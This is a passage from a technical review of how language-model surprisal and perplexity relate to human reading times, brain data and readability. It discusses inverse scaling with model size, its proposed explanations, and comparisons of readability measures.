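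### Brain scans and internal layers

Inverse scaling might be specific to reading times. Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022) found no clear trend in brain-imaging data, but they tested only a few models. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested the same 17 models as Oh and Schuler on two sets of functional MRI recordings, which track blood flow in the brain. In one set, 78 people listened to the Natural Stories. In the other, 14 people read short passages one sentence at a time.

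Fit fell significantly with model size on both datasets, though less strictly than for reading times. On the second dataset, larger models still fit worse when Lin and Schuler averaged the recordings over participants, but the trend was no longer significant.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, object that these comparisons use only a model's final layer. They calculated surprisal from every layer of 21 models, the largest with 66 billion parameters, by applying the final prediction step to each layer's output, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did. Surprisal from the internal layers of larger models matched human data at least as well as surprisal from smaller models.

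The best layer depended on how reading time was measured. For self-paced reading times in Natural Stories, layers in the first fifth of the network improved the fit by 23.6 in the study's units, and those in the last fifth improved it by 7.1. For times from the Maze task, where readers choose the next word, the first fifth improved the fit by 1.6 and the last fifth by 31.8.

In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) note that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure and calculated its fit on the same data, which favours models with many layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues' result also leaves the original finding in place, because a model's perplexity comes from its final layer. But it qualifies the claim that large models as a whole are unlike readers, since some of their internal layers track reading times well.

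### A test in Chinese

The most recent test of scale, from October 2026, shows that the direction of the trend can depend on the text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text. The models shared one design and vocabulary, and the team saved 40 copies of each during training. The eye-tracking data came from 30 people reading a translated detective novel, 98 reading news reports and 39 reading encyclopedia-style passages.

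The table shows the gain in log-likelihood from surprisal, averaged over the later part of training. The datasets differ in size, so gains can be compared only within a row.

| Text | Measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | First fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| Novel | Total duration | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News | First fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
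| News | Total duration | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia | First fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Encyclopedia | Total duration | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the novel, the largest model was best for both measures. On the news reports, the gain for first fixations fell by 42% from the smallest to the largest model. The gain for total duration peaked at 160 million parameters and then fell by 22%, though the largest model still did slightly better than the smallest. The decline was greatest on the encyclopedia passages, where the three smallest models did about equally well on total duration, but the largest model's gain was 72% below the smallest model's.

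Even so, surprisal improved the predictions for every model, text and measure, at every point in training. That contradicts two earlier studies that found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading times. The team suggests that one of them missed the effect because it used small datasets and models not trained mainly on Chinese.

Training had similarly mixed effects. The largest model's fit to total durations on the news reports peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure, and then fell by 24%. On the encyclopedia passages, it peaked after about 170 million tokens and then lost 85% of its gain. On the novel, it peaked after about 13.5 billion tokens and then lost 3%.

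Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest that inverse scaling occurs because reading times depend mainly on the statistics of short word sequences. In ordinary reading, the eyes usually move on from a word within a quarter of a second, which in their view leaves little time to use the full context. A model that also learns longer-range patterns would then predict words better but reading times worse. Zhu and colleagues also tested this explanation. In English, the Pythia copies whose surprisals most resembled those of n-gram models tended to correlate best with reading times.

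To test this in Chinese, Zhu and colleagues measured each saved model's n-gram-likeness, the correlation between its surprisals and those of n-gram models trained on Chinese Wikipedia. On the news reports, the saved models most like two- and three-word n-gram models also had the highest correlations with reading times, and n-gram-likeness correlated with this fit to reading times at 0.85 to 0.99. On the novel, the correlations were negative, from −0.28 to −0.90, so saved models less like n-gram models matched readers better.

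The results on the novel also show that moving away from n-gram statistics need not harm the fit much. In the largest model, the correlation with three-word statistics was 0.19 below its peak on both the novel and the news. The gain in fit fell by only 1% to 3% on the novel, depending on the measure, but by 24% to 41% on the news.

The n-gram models were trained on Wikipedia, so they may fit news and encyclopedia text better than fiction, which could bias the comparison against the novel. Genre might also explain why the novel behaved differently, although the study included only one novel. Genre is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Oh and colleagues found the usual decline on an English detective novel, with models in a similar range of sizes.

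### How large the tested models are

The largest model in direct comparisons of size within a family is the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, from 2022. GPT-3, from 2020, has over 100 billion parameters, but Shain and colleagues compared it with models from other families, and test texts in its training data may have affected its result. Later papers have not compared larger models within a family. Riccio and Maturo still treat inverse scaling as established in 2026, but the largest of their ten models has 6.9 billion parameters.

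The strongest systems of 2026 are several generations newer than the models in these studies, and their developers mostly do not publish how large they are. The studied models trained on about 15 to 300 billion tokens, whereas the newer text collections that Michaelov and Levy analysed contain trillions. Current systems are also trained further to follow instructions and solve problems, which changes the probabilities they assign to words.

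Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger models to fit substantially worse. Their prediction goes beyond the model sizes tested so far, and results for the Chinese novel suggest that the trend may not hold for every text. For predicting word-by-word reading times in English prose, the evidence supports using a small pre-trained model, such as the smallest GPT-2, as the reference model. Very small or barely trained models are also poor choices because their fit has not yet peaked.

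Even with inverse scaling, a larger model can give lower perplexity to text that people read faster. Suppose people read one text at 250 ms per word and another at 220 ms. A small model gives the texts perplexities of 60 and 30, and a large model gives them 25 and 15. Both models give the faster text the lower perplexity. The large model can still fit the times on individual words worse, for example because it gives the names in both texts too little surprisal. Inverse scaling therefore doesn't settle whether low perplexity goes with faster reading across many texts.

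## Why larger models diverge from human readers

To explain inverse scaling, researchers have examined the kinds of words that large models predict well, the amount of context they use, the texts they may have seen during training, and the final layer, which supplies the probabilities.

### Rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced larger models' poorer predictions of reading times to infrequent words. They used surprisals from 25 models in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families to predict reading times on Natural Stories, Dundee, Provo and the English detective novel in GECO. They then sorted the words of each collection into five equal groups by frequency and calculated the regressions' mean squared error in each group.

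On all four collections, the errors were largest, and grew most steeply with model size, for the rarest fifth of the words. The large models gave these words much lower surprisals than the small models did, so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. For common words, the surprisals hardly differed between models.

A rare technical term shows how this happens. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose "bradycardia", the medical term for a slow heartbeat, appears about once every 16 million words, which gives it a surprisal of 24 bits without any context. An article describes a patient's slow pulse and, several paragraphs later, contains the sentence "The cardiologist diagnosed bradycardia".

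| Context the model uses | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 bits | 24 bits |
| "The cardiologist diagnosed" | 13 bits | 8 bits |
| The whole article | 12 bits | 3 bits |

At 3 ms per bit, the small model's surprisal of 12 bits for "bradycardia" predicts 36 ms of extra reading time, and the large model's 3 bits predicts 9 ms. A surprisal of 3 bits means the large model gives the word a probability of one in eight. Few readers would expect it that strongly, so most will take longer over it than the large model predicts, though a cardiologist might not.

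The pattern in the table follows an experiment in which Oh and colleagues cut the context of eight Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisals on the rarest fifth of words rose for every model, but more for the larger ones, so larger models get more help from distant words. Even with nine tokens, the larger models still gave rare words lower surprisals than the smaller ones did, because they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

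In their first 256 training steps, the Pythia models mainly learned to predict common words. They learned rarer words later. Models of different sizes gave similar surprisals up to step 1,000, but from step 2,000 the larger models gave lower surprisals, especially for the rarest words. The reading-time regressions' errors on these words shrank until step 1,000, where Oh and Schuler had found the best fit, and then grew again, faster for the larger models.

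These results show where the misfit occurs, but its cause is still partly unclear. The regressions already included word frequency, so a separate slowdown for rare words, of the kind Shain found, does not remove the misfit. Oh and colleagues suggest two interpretations. Rare words may slow readers for reasons unrelated to expectation, or the large models' extra training may have removed a frequency effect that a more human-like surprisal would contain. The study did not measure readers' predictions. It inferred from reading times that large models predict rare words with superhuman accuracy, and cloze data are too coarse to check this claim.

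Oh and colleagues expected the explanation to hold in other languages, provided the models were large enough and trained on enough text. The Chinese results support this only in part, since the largest model fit the novel best.

### Short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy look to context instead of frequency. They propose that reading times follow the statistics of short sequences, drawing on the order in which neural networks learn. The networks' predictions first resemble single-word frequencies, then two-word and three-word statistics, and only later reflect patterns that span more text.

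One argument starts from how little time a reader has for each word. The N400, an electrical brain response that researchers associate with retrieving a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 ms after the word appears. Responses associated with fitting the word into its context come later still. Readers have usually moved on to another word before these responses occur. An eye movement takes 20 to 40 ms, and the brain must start preparing it at least 110 ms in advance.

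Suppose a reader looks at "boiling" for 250 ms, takes 40 ms to move to "cauldron" and looks at that for 250 ms. The brain must start preparing to leave "cauldron" 110 ms before the eyes move, which is 250 + 40 + 250 − 110 = 430 ms after the reader first saw "boiling" (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450 ms). The brain may still be retrieving the meaning of "boiling" then, in which case it cannot yet have combined that word with everything before it. Predicting a word from a short sequence requires only knowing which words came before, and the reader knows that sooner.

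This reasoning applies only to the most recent word. By the time the eyes reach "cauldron", the brain has had longer to process the words before "boiling", and Michaelov and Levy accept that this earlier context may affect reading time. They expect its effect to be hard to detect in natural prose, because writers do not design it around difficult constructions.

Their first experiment used no neural networks. They counted word sequences in six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, computed surprisals from the counts, and correlated these with the average reading times of 2,449 words in the Provo Corpus. They report 470 participants, but the eye movements come from 84 readers, and the larger figure is close to the number of people who supplied the corpus's cloze answers. Surprisal based on a word's frequency alone, or on the word and the one before it, correlated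 best with reading times. The correlation fell with each further word of context. For short sequences, counting more text slightly improved the correlation, so there was no inverse scaling.

The second experiment used the ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. The researchers correlated each saved copy's surprisals with reading times and with n-gram surprisals from its training text. The two correlations rose and fell together. Earlier work by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen had found that the Pythia models' resemblance to two- and three-word statistics peaks around training step 1,000, when the fit to reading times also peaks. Across the saved copies, resemblance to two-word statistics had a correlation of 0.99 with the surprisals' fit to first-pass duration, compared with 0.74 for resemblance to single-word frequency.

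A third experiment added the GECO novel and two more model families, one of which included 22 models with up to 2 billion parameters. Across all families, texts and reading measures, the corresponding figures for two- and three-word statistics were between 0.88 and 0.99.

Such high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Any property of a model that peaks at the same stage of training, including how the model treats rare words, would correlate with the fit in the same way. The experiments also correlate surprisal directly with reading time and do not measure what it predicts beyond word length and frequency. Rare words tend to be long and slow to read, so surprisal that closely follows word frequency will correlate with reading time partly for that reason. In Chinese, Zhu and colleagues found the predicted pattern on news but the opposite pattern on the novel.

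Regressions provide a more direct test. Michaelov and Levy cite a 2025 study in which Oh and Schuler added single-word and two-word surprisal to regressions that already included a language model's surprisal. These simple statistics improved the fit more when the model was better at predicting text, as one would expect if the strongest models had lost information that the simple statistics still contain.

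### Texts the models had already seen

Oh and colleagues searched two training collections for the reading materials and found inverse scaling even in models trained without those materials.

Some overlap occurs by chance because common phrases appear in many texts. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each shared sequence was to occur at least once in a collection of that size, and treated any sequence with a likelihood below 5% as suspicious. Matches of more than 100 tokens appeared at most twice among billions of tokens. Their clean training set excluded every suspicious match.

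The effect grew stronger when they trained the models further on the reading materials. They consider each step of this extra training an upper limit on the effect of seeing the same text once during ordinary training, because the exposure was so recent.

However, the clean models were much smaller than the largest models that show inverse scaling, so the experiment cannot show how much leakage contributes to the larger models' misfit.

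### Earlier layers

The good fit that Kuribayashi and colleagues found in large models extends across many internal layers. In models with a billion or more parameters, typically about 80% of the internal layers fit better than the best final layer in the same model family. The share was smaller with a different method, the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer so that its output resembles the final prediction. With this lens, the share fell below half on some datasets for the largest Pythia models.

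The internal layers may fit better because they use less context. In the models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested, surprisals from deeper layers were less like those of a bigram model and more like those of the largest OPT model. On the Dundee data, switching from the last layer to the best one reduced the regression's errors most for rare words and long words. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes later work in which shallow layers suited ordinary reading and deeper layers suited sentences with difficult syntax.

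The result has exceptions. On the Maze version of Natural Stories, larger models fit worse even at their best layer. Among multilingual models, larger ones still fit worse in several languages. There is also no rule for choosing a layer in advance, a question Kuribayashi and colleagues leave open.

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times directly from a model's layers, without converting them to probabilities. Each layer represents a word as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the multilingual model mGPT. On the Provo Corpus, the best early layer reduced squared error more than ordinary surprisal did for first fixations (17.9 against 2.3) and gaze durations (57.2 against 40.0). Surprisal did better for total duration, reducing the error by 291 against the layer's 198.

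The advantage was less consistent outside English. In Greek, Russian and Turkish, surprisal predicted gaze durations better than the lists of numbers did. Tsipidi and colleagues did not compare sizes within a model family, and their largest model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so their results do not show that early layers undo inverse scaling. Thousands of predictors can also fit reading times without reflecting anything the model has learned. Riccio and Maturo cite a study in which lists from untrained networks of the same size fit the data much of the way as well. Tsipidi and colleagues lacked the resources to run that check on their own models, but they confirmed that the predictions got worse when they shuffled the reading times.

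Riccio and Maturo instead asked how far through the network a word's prediction settles. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal, weighted by the size of each change, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a network has four layers, and the surprisals of "river" and "ledger" both fall from 15 bits to 5. For "river", the first layer removes 8 bits and the second removes 2. For "ledger", nothing changes until the third layer removes 2 bits and the fourth removes 8. The resolution depth is about 0.18 for "river" and 0.83 for "ledger".

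Across eight English datasets and ten models, people took longer to read words that settled late than equally surprising words that settled early. Riccio and Maturo chose the best single layer using only the training data and tested on the rest, which avoids the fault they found in the earlier layer study. Resolution depth still improved the predictions, by about a third as much as contextual entropy did. The improvement varied across datasets, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when they averaged over datasets instead of pooling all the words.

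### Bringing model probabilities closer to readers

If large models use too much context, researchers can shorten it. Kuribayashi and others reported in 2022 that a shorter context window improved the fit to reading times. Oh and colleagues think this helps because it weakens the associations that large models use to predict rare words. In the "bradycardia" example, the shorter window raises the large model's surprisal from 3 bits to 8, still well below the small model's 13. *From Exposure to Expectation* reported a smaller surprisal effect for shorter contexts, but this need not contradict the 2022 result, because an effect can shrink without the overall prediction getting worse.

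A recency bias is a gentler restriction that keeps the whole context available to the model but gives distant words less weight, for example through a penalty that grows steadily with distance. Michaelov and Levy cite studies by De Varda and Marelli (2024) and by Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) in which such a bias improved the fit. Cotterell's charge of circularity would also apply to the penalty if researchers tuned it to fit the reading times.

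Temperature scaling leaves the context alone and flattens the model's probabilities. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/T}}$$

Values of $T$ above 1 make the model less confident. Suppose only four words can follow a context, with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and $T$ is 2. The square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6.

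| Original probability | Original surprisal | Probability at $T=2$ | Surprisal at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.30 bits | 0.56 | 0.83 bits |
| 0.09 | 3.47 bits | 0.19 | 2.42 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 0.06 | 4.00 bits |

The expected word becomes more surprising and the unexpected ones less so. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows what this can do for the fit:

$$-\log_2 p_T(w) = \frac{s(w)}{T} + \log_2 \sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/T}$$

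Dividing every surprisal by $T$ doesn't change the fit of a linear regression (see the first section), so any change must come from the sum. The sum is the same for every word that could follow the context, and it is larger where the model is less certain. Temperature scaling therefore works much like adding contextual entropy, which Pimentel and colleagues had found useful for predicting reading times. The model also splits some words, mostly rare ones, into several tokens. The sum is added once per token, so the surprisal of these words rises relative to that of common words. Either effect could improve the fit, so a better fit would not by itself show that the model had been too confident about rare words.

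The most flexible remedy is to train directly on reading times, as Yoshida and colleagues did with garden-path sentences. According to Cotterell, Kiegeland and others had already trained a model this way in 2024, and they asked what such a model explains. Because the training can in principle correct any misfit, its success does not favour one explanation of inverse scaling over another.

### Which explanations fit together

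The rare-word and short-sequence explanations may partly describe the same stage of training. Around step 1,000, the Pythia models have learned short sequences but do not yet predict rare words very well. The associations they learn afterwards make them less like n-gram models and better at rare words. The layer results fit both explanations, since early layers resemble n-gram models and help most with rare words. Leakage can add to the misfit under any of these explanations.

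The rare-word and short-sequence explanations lead to different predictions about rare words in familiar pairs. "Presley" is uncommon, but it very often follows "Elvis", so two-word statistics give it a low surprisal and predict a short reading time. Oh and Schuler found that large models predict reading times that are too short for names in general. If that also holds for names in familiar pairs, two-word statistics should underpredict their reading times too. The rare-word explanation implies that large models associate even neighbouring words more strongly than readers do, whereas Michaelov and Levy expect the statistics of the most common short sequences to match readers well. Nobody has yet compared the two explanations on familiar pairs containing a rare word in a single experiment.

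The two accounts also make different predictions about slower responses. If readers fall back on short sequences because their eyes move on so quickly, the misfit should disappear when they have more time. Michaelov and Levy cite evidence that better language models predict the N400 better, although they predict reading times worse. Other slow measures don't show this improvement. The fit to Maze data on Natural Stories gets worse with each increase in model size, and Lin and Schuler found inverse scaling in brain-imaging data, which track slow changes in blood flow. The rare-word account does not depend on time pressure, so it is more consistent with these results.

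## From single words to whole texts

Inverse scaling does not settle whether people find the text with lower average surprisal easier to read when the same model scores two texts. The word-level results suggest they should, because each bit of surprisal adds a few milliseconds to reading time. But perplexity does not account for a text's length, and texts differ in much besides surprisal.

### Total effort and average effort

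Suppose every word costs a reader a fixed time $a$, plus $b$ milliseconds for each bit of surprisal. Real words differ in length and frequency, so $a$ stands for an average. If a text has $W$ words, which the model splits into $N$ tokens, the total reading time is

$$T = aW + bN \log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

because $N \log_2(\text{perplexity})$ is the sum of all the surprisals. Total time therefore depends on the sum, while perplexity reflects only the average. The table compares a long, predictable text with a short, less predictable one, assuming one token per word, 200 ms for every word and 4 ms for every bit.

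| | Long text | Short text |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 400 | 100 |
| Average surprisal | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 |
| Total surprisal | 800 bits | 300 bits |
| Time per word | 208 ms | 212 ms |
| Total time | 83.2 s | 21.2 s |

The long text has half the perplexity of the short one but takes people almost four times as long to read. If both convey the same information, the short text is less work to read.

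Padding makes the problem worse. If a writer adds 100 words of 1 bit each to the short text, its average surprisal falls from 3 bits to 2 and its perplexity from 8 to 4. But the added words contribute little, and the text now takes 41.6 seconds to read, nearly twice as long as before.

Perplexity could still predict how fast people read each word, but the expected effect is small. Halving the perplexity removes one bit per token, which would save about 4 ms on a word that takes more than 200 ms to read.

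The number of tokens per word also matters, because perplexity is an average over tokens. A text of everyday words might have 1.2 tokens per word, and one full of technical terms might have 2. If both have a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits per token, the everyday text has 3.6 bits per word and the technical one has 6. The everyday text would need a perplexity of 32 to reach 6 bits per word. Averaging surprisal over words instead of tokens avoids this distortion.

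An average also does not show how surprisal is spread over a text. Suppose two 100-word passages both average 3 bits per word. In the first, every word has 3 bits, while the second has one word with 18 bits and 99 with about 2.85 each. The table gives the part of the reading time that comes from surprisal, in arbitrary units comparable only within a row.

| Assumed cost of a word | Even passage | Passage with one spike | Difference |
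|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (straight line) | 300 | 300 | None |
| Surprisal to the power 4/3 | 433 | 447 | 3% |
| Surprisal squared | 900 | 1,127 | 25% |

Shain and colleagues found that the straight line fits best, though they could not rule out a slight upward curve. They considered the squared version too steep. So in a passage of this length, unlike in the earlier four-word examples, a single improbable word makes little difference to the total. The exception is a word that forces the reader to reanalyse the sentence. In Huang and colleagues' garden-path sentences, about four extra bits of surprisal came with a delay of more than 300 ms, which neither the average nor the sum would reveal.

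### Readability formulas

Long before language models, educators estimated how readable a text was with formulas based on word and sentence length. The Coleman-Liau index, from 1975, is typical:

$$\text{grade} = 0.0588\,L - 0.296\,S - 15.8$$

Here $L$ is the number of letters per 100 words and $S$ is the number of sentences per 100 words. A text that averages 4.91 letters per word and 20.8 words per sentence has an $L$ of 491 and an $S$ of 4.8. Its score is about 11.6, which corresponds to eleventh or twelfth grade in an American school.

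Most of these formulas are imperfect evidence about reading ease because their designers chose the weights to match people's scores on comprehension tests or on cloze tests, which Taylor first developed to measure readability. The formulas' scores therefore partly reflect how hard the tests were. Rudolf Flesch, who devised several of the best-known formulas, noted in 1948 that data on how easily adults read the passages would be a far better criterion, but that nobody had collected them.

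*Surprisal Takes It All* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) uses eye-tracking data, which Flesch lacked, to compare readability formulas with surprisal and other measures. The team then expanded the study to 638 readers and 20 readability methods, and *Computational Linguistics* accepted the new version in July 2026.

### The same news in two wordings

The texts were 30 *Guardian* articles, 162 paragraphs in all, from a website for teachers of English. A member of the site's staff had rewritten each article in simpler language. Each participant read some original paragraphs and some simplified ones, but never both versions of the same paragraph. The participants included native speakers and people who had learned English as a second language.

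The table shows what the editors changed. The surprisals come from Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model in the study, with 70 million parameters. The last three rows are calculated from the averages above them.

| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paragraph | 119.9 | 97.1 |
| Words per sentence | 20.8 | 16.9 |
| Characters per word | 4.91 | 4.72 |
| Average surprisal per word | 5.01 bits | 4.77 bits |
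| Perplexity implied by that average | 32 | 27 |
| Total surprisal per paragraph | 601 bits | 463 bits |
| Coleman-Liau grade | 11.6 | 10.2 |

Simplification lowered average surprisal by about 5% and total surprisal by 23%, the latter mostly because the editors cut words. A separate list in the paper gives Pythia-70M a perplexity of 49 on the same dataset, without explaining why this differs from the perplexities of 32 and 27 implied by the average surprisals.

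Readers found the simplified versions easier. In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues found that simplification reduced the native speakers' total duration by about 12 ms per word, though only 42% of them individually showed a clear gain.

Lower surprisal can account for only a small part of that saving. A drop of 0.24 bits saves 1.6 ms at the 6.7 ms per bit that Berzak and colleagues estimated from the same collection. The shorter words save another 2.4 ms at their estimate of 12.7 ms per letter. That leaves about 8 of the 12 ms for other changes, such as more common words, simpler sentences and less rereading. This rough calculation suggests that a change in perplexity can accompany easier reading without accounting for most of the gain.

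### How surprisal compared with other measures

To compare the methods, Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated how much each sentence's or paragraph's readability score changed between the two versions, and how much the average reader's eye movements changed. If a sentence's surprisal fell from 5.5 to 4.9 bits and its average total duration from 320 to 305 ms, it contributed one data point, pairing a drop of 0.6 bits with a drop of 15 ms. They then measured the correlation across 790 pairs of sentences and, separately, across the 162 pairs of paragraphs. A high correlation means that the sentences whose scores improved most also tended to be the ones that became easier to read by the largest amount.

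The study measured reading ease in three ways: how long readers looked at the words they fixated, how many words they skipped, and how often their eyes jumped back. Surprisal was the best predictor overall, followed by word length, word frequency and contextual entropy. All four did better than widely used readability methods.

The 2025 version, which covered only native speakers, breaks the results down further. Surprisal was the best predictor of skipping and backward jumps, and it roughly tied with word length for total duration and reading speed. Coleman-Liau was the best traditional formula, and it also beat three newer formulas that rely on automated linguistic analysis. One of those newer formulas was based on people's judgements of which text they had read faster, so readers may not be good at reporting their own speed. Most of the formulas did not correlate significantly with backward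 jumps. Measures of memory load, such as the distance between linked words, also did very poorly, although memory clearly affects how people read difficult sentences.

The pattern held for whole paragraphs, and also for people who had read a question first and were searching for the answer.

The enlarged study also asked large language models to rate texts, either from 1 (very easy) to 100 (very difficult) or by the school grade they suited. Some prompts listed things to consider, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and others did not. The ratings predicted reading ease less well than surprisal did, even though a model rating a text can in principle consider its meaning and organisation as well as its wording.

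Perplexity was one of the 20 methods, and it also did worse than average surprisal. Reading time rises roughly in a straight line with surprisal, but perplexity grows exponentially with it, because perplexity is two raised to the power of average surprisal. If an editor lowers the average surprisal of one sentence from 6 bits to 5.5 and of another from 4 to 3, the second edit should reduce reading time per word more, but the first reduces perplexity more (from 64 to about 45, compared with 16 to 8).

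| | Fall in surprisal | Fall in perplexity | Time saved per word at 4 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.5 bits | 64 to 45, a fall of 19 | 2 ms |
| Second sentence | 1 bit | 16 to 8, a fall of 8 | 4 ms |

Perplexity falls more in the first sentence, although the reader saves twice as much time on the second. Gruteke Klein and colleagues also think this mismatch probably explains the gap. Anyone who uses perplexity to estimate reading ease should therefore take its logarithm before comparing or averaging texts.

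Two related scores did no better. One adjusts for rare words by subtracting a sentence's average surprisal from the average its words would have without context. It was less reliable than surprisal alone. The other masks each word in turn and has a model predict it from the words on both sides. It did worse than some traditional formulas, perhaps because readers haven't yet seen the words to the right.

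### Larger models on the same texts

Because Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, the team repeated the analysis with 31 other models of up to 13 billion parameters. Perplexity on these texts ranged from 49 for Pythia-70M to 8.4 for the largest Llama-2 model tested.

The uncontrolled analysis correlated surprisal with reading ease across all the sentences, while the controlled analysis used the changes between versions. The table shows how much the correlation grew with each one-point increase in a model's perplexity. This assumes that the regression used untransformed perplexity, as the paper's formula indicates.

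| Measure | Uncontrolled | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Total duration | 0.0062 | 0.0027 |
| Skipping | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| Backward jumps | 0.0024 | No significant change |

All the significant slopes are positive, so models with higher perplexity predicted reading ease better, consistent with inverse scaling. Between the models with the lowest and highest perplexity, the correlation for total duration would differ by about 0.25 without controls and by about 0.11 with them. The choice of model therefore matters much less when the comparison holds content constant.

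This is probably because much of the large models' error cancels out. Oh and Schuler found that these models give too little surprisal to names and rare words, but a simplified article about Elvis Presley still contains his name. The same error therefore appears in both versions, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. The paper does not test this explanation.

These results cover English news that a person simplified by intuition. They do not show how surprisal performs on texts that a program simplified, on other kinds of writing, or with children, for whom schools most often use readability scores.

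### Labels, classifiers and ratings

Most readability research uses difficulty labels instead of eye movements. Teachers assign texts to school grades, or people compare two texts and say which is easier. These labels are easier to collect than eye-tracking data and cover many more texts, but they record opinions about difficulty instead of reading effort.

In the CLEAR corpus, surprisal correlates moderately with teachers' judgments of how easy a text is. The corpus contains 4,724 excerpts for American pupils from third to twelfth grade, each with an easiness score that researchers derived from teachers' comparisons of pairs of excerpts. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between these scores and surprisal from Pythia-70M, so texts with lower surprisal tended to have higher easiness scores. Surprisal accounts for about 18% of the variation in the scores. Predictions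 of easiness from surprisal were off by 0.74 on average, on a scale from −3.6 to 1.7.

A comparison of Wikipedia with Simple English Wikipedia gives the opposite result. In a collection of over 100,000 sentences from each, the simple sentences are shorter and use shorter, more common words, yet their average surprisal is slightly higher, at 5.98 bits against 5.91. The difference may be due more to the collection than to surprisal, since an earlier check found that about half of the simple sentences were either no simpler than their supposed counterparts or did not match them.

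Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neural Language Model Perplexity Related to Readability?*, found almost no relation between perplexity and readability in Italian. They measured each sentence's perplexity with GePpeTto, an Italian model of the GPT-2 type, and its difficulty with READ-IT. READ-IT estimates how likely a sentence is to come from a difficult text, from 0 for the easiest sentences to 1 for the hardest. If low perplexity meant easy reading, the two scores would rise together.

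| Texts | Sentences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Web sentences in complex and simple versions | 125,977 | −0.031 |
| Children's stories and teaching texts, with simplified versions | 1,644 | 0.014 |
| News, scientific prose and fiction, in easy and hard varieties | 56,685 | 0.026 |
| Mixed genres | 24,998 | −0.054 |
| Tweets | 3,660 | −0.038 |

Every correlation is close to zero. Four of the five are statistically significant because the samples are large, but three of those four have the wrong sign.

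Two sentences from the study illustrate the mismatch. One, which means "The theft has taken place Thursday night", has a READ-IT score of 0.25 and a perplexity of about 40,738. The other, "The bioethics committee: no to euthanasia", has the highest possible difficulty score and a perplexity of 11. The perplexity of the first is extreme for a plain sentence, since it corresponds to an average of more than 15 bits per token.

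Sentence length probably explains part of the missing correlation. Without any preceding text, a model has little basis for predicting the first word, and in a short sentence that word weighs heavily in the average. If the first word has a surprisal of 12 bits and every other word has 4, a 5-word sentence has a perplexity of about 49 and a 20-word sentence about 21. READ-IT, by contrast, tends to rate long sentences as harder. In the mixed-genre texts, the number of tokens correlated at −0.27 with perplexity and at 0.39 with READ-IT's score. Gruteke Klein and colleagues also scored single sentences, but they compared two versions of the same sentence, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

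The study also didn't test human readers. READ-IT was trained on newspaper articles to separate difficult texts from easy ones. A weak correlation with its output could mean that perplexity is a poor measure of difficulty, that READ-IT is, or both. Miaschi and colleagues also cite then-unpublished work in which a language model gave articles for adults lower perplexity than texts for younger readers. This is plausible even if the adult articles are harder, because models train on a lot of writing for adults.

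Martinc, Pollak and Robnik-Šikonja (2019) are more optimistic in *Supervised and unsupervised neural approaches to text readability*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2021. They built readability scores from language models' predictions, without training on readability labels, and tested them on labelled texts in two languages. They describe the approach as robust and transferable across languages, and stress that it can be adapted to a particular task and set of texts. A score adapted in this way is a different tool from the perplexity of a single general-purpose model.

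*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared readability metrics with human judgements on five English datasets. The conference version tested 15 popular metrics and 5 that use language models against about 1,200 judgements. Four of the model-based metrics consistently took the top four places for agreement with human judgements, while the best traditional metric had an average rank of 7.8. An earlier version, with 897 judgements and six model-based metrics, gave the same ordering.

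The result favours model-based metrics as a group, not perplexity in particular. Belem and colleagues also found that a text's topic and the information it contains strongly shape how comprehensible people find it, beyond surface features such as word length. Because readers' judgements of comprehensibility partly reflect the subject, a metric can match those judgements by responding to the subject too.

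The studies of labels therefore disagree, and they differ in language, model, whether they score sentences or longer passages, and who or what supplied the labels.

### Three kinds of Chinese text

Reading times from unrelated texts don't settle the matter by themselves either. Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of model size differed between their three Chinese collections. They also report each collection's perplexity under Qwen2.5-0.5B and its mean reading times, which leave out skipped words.

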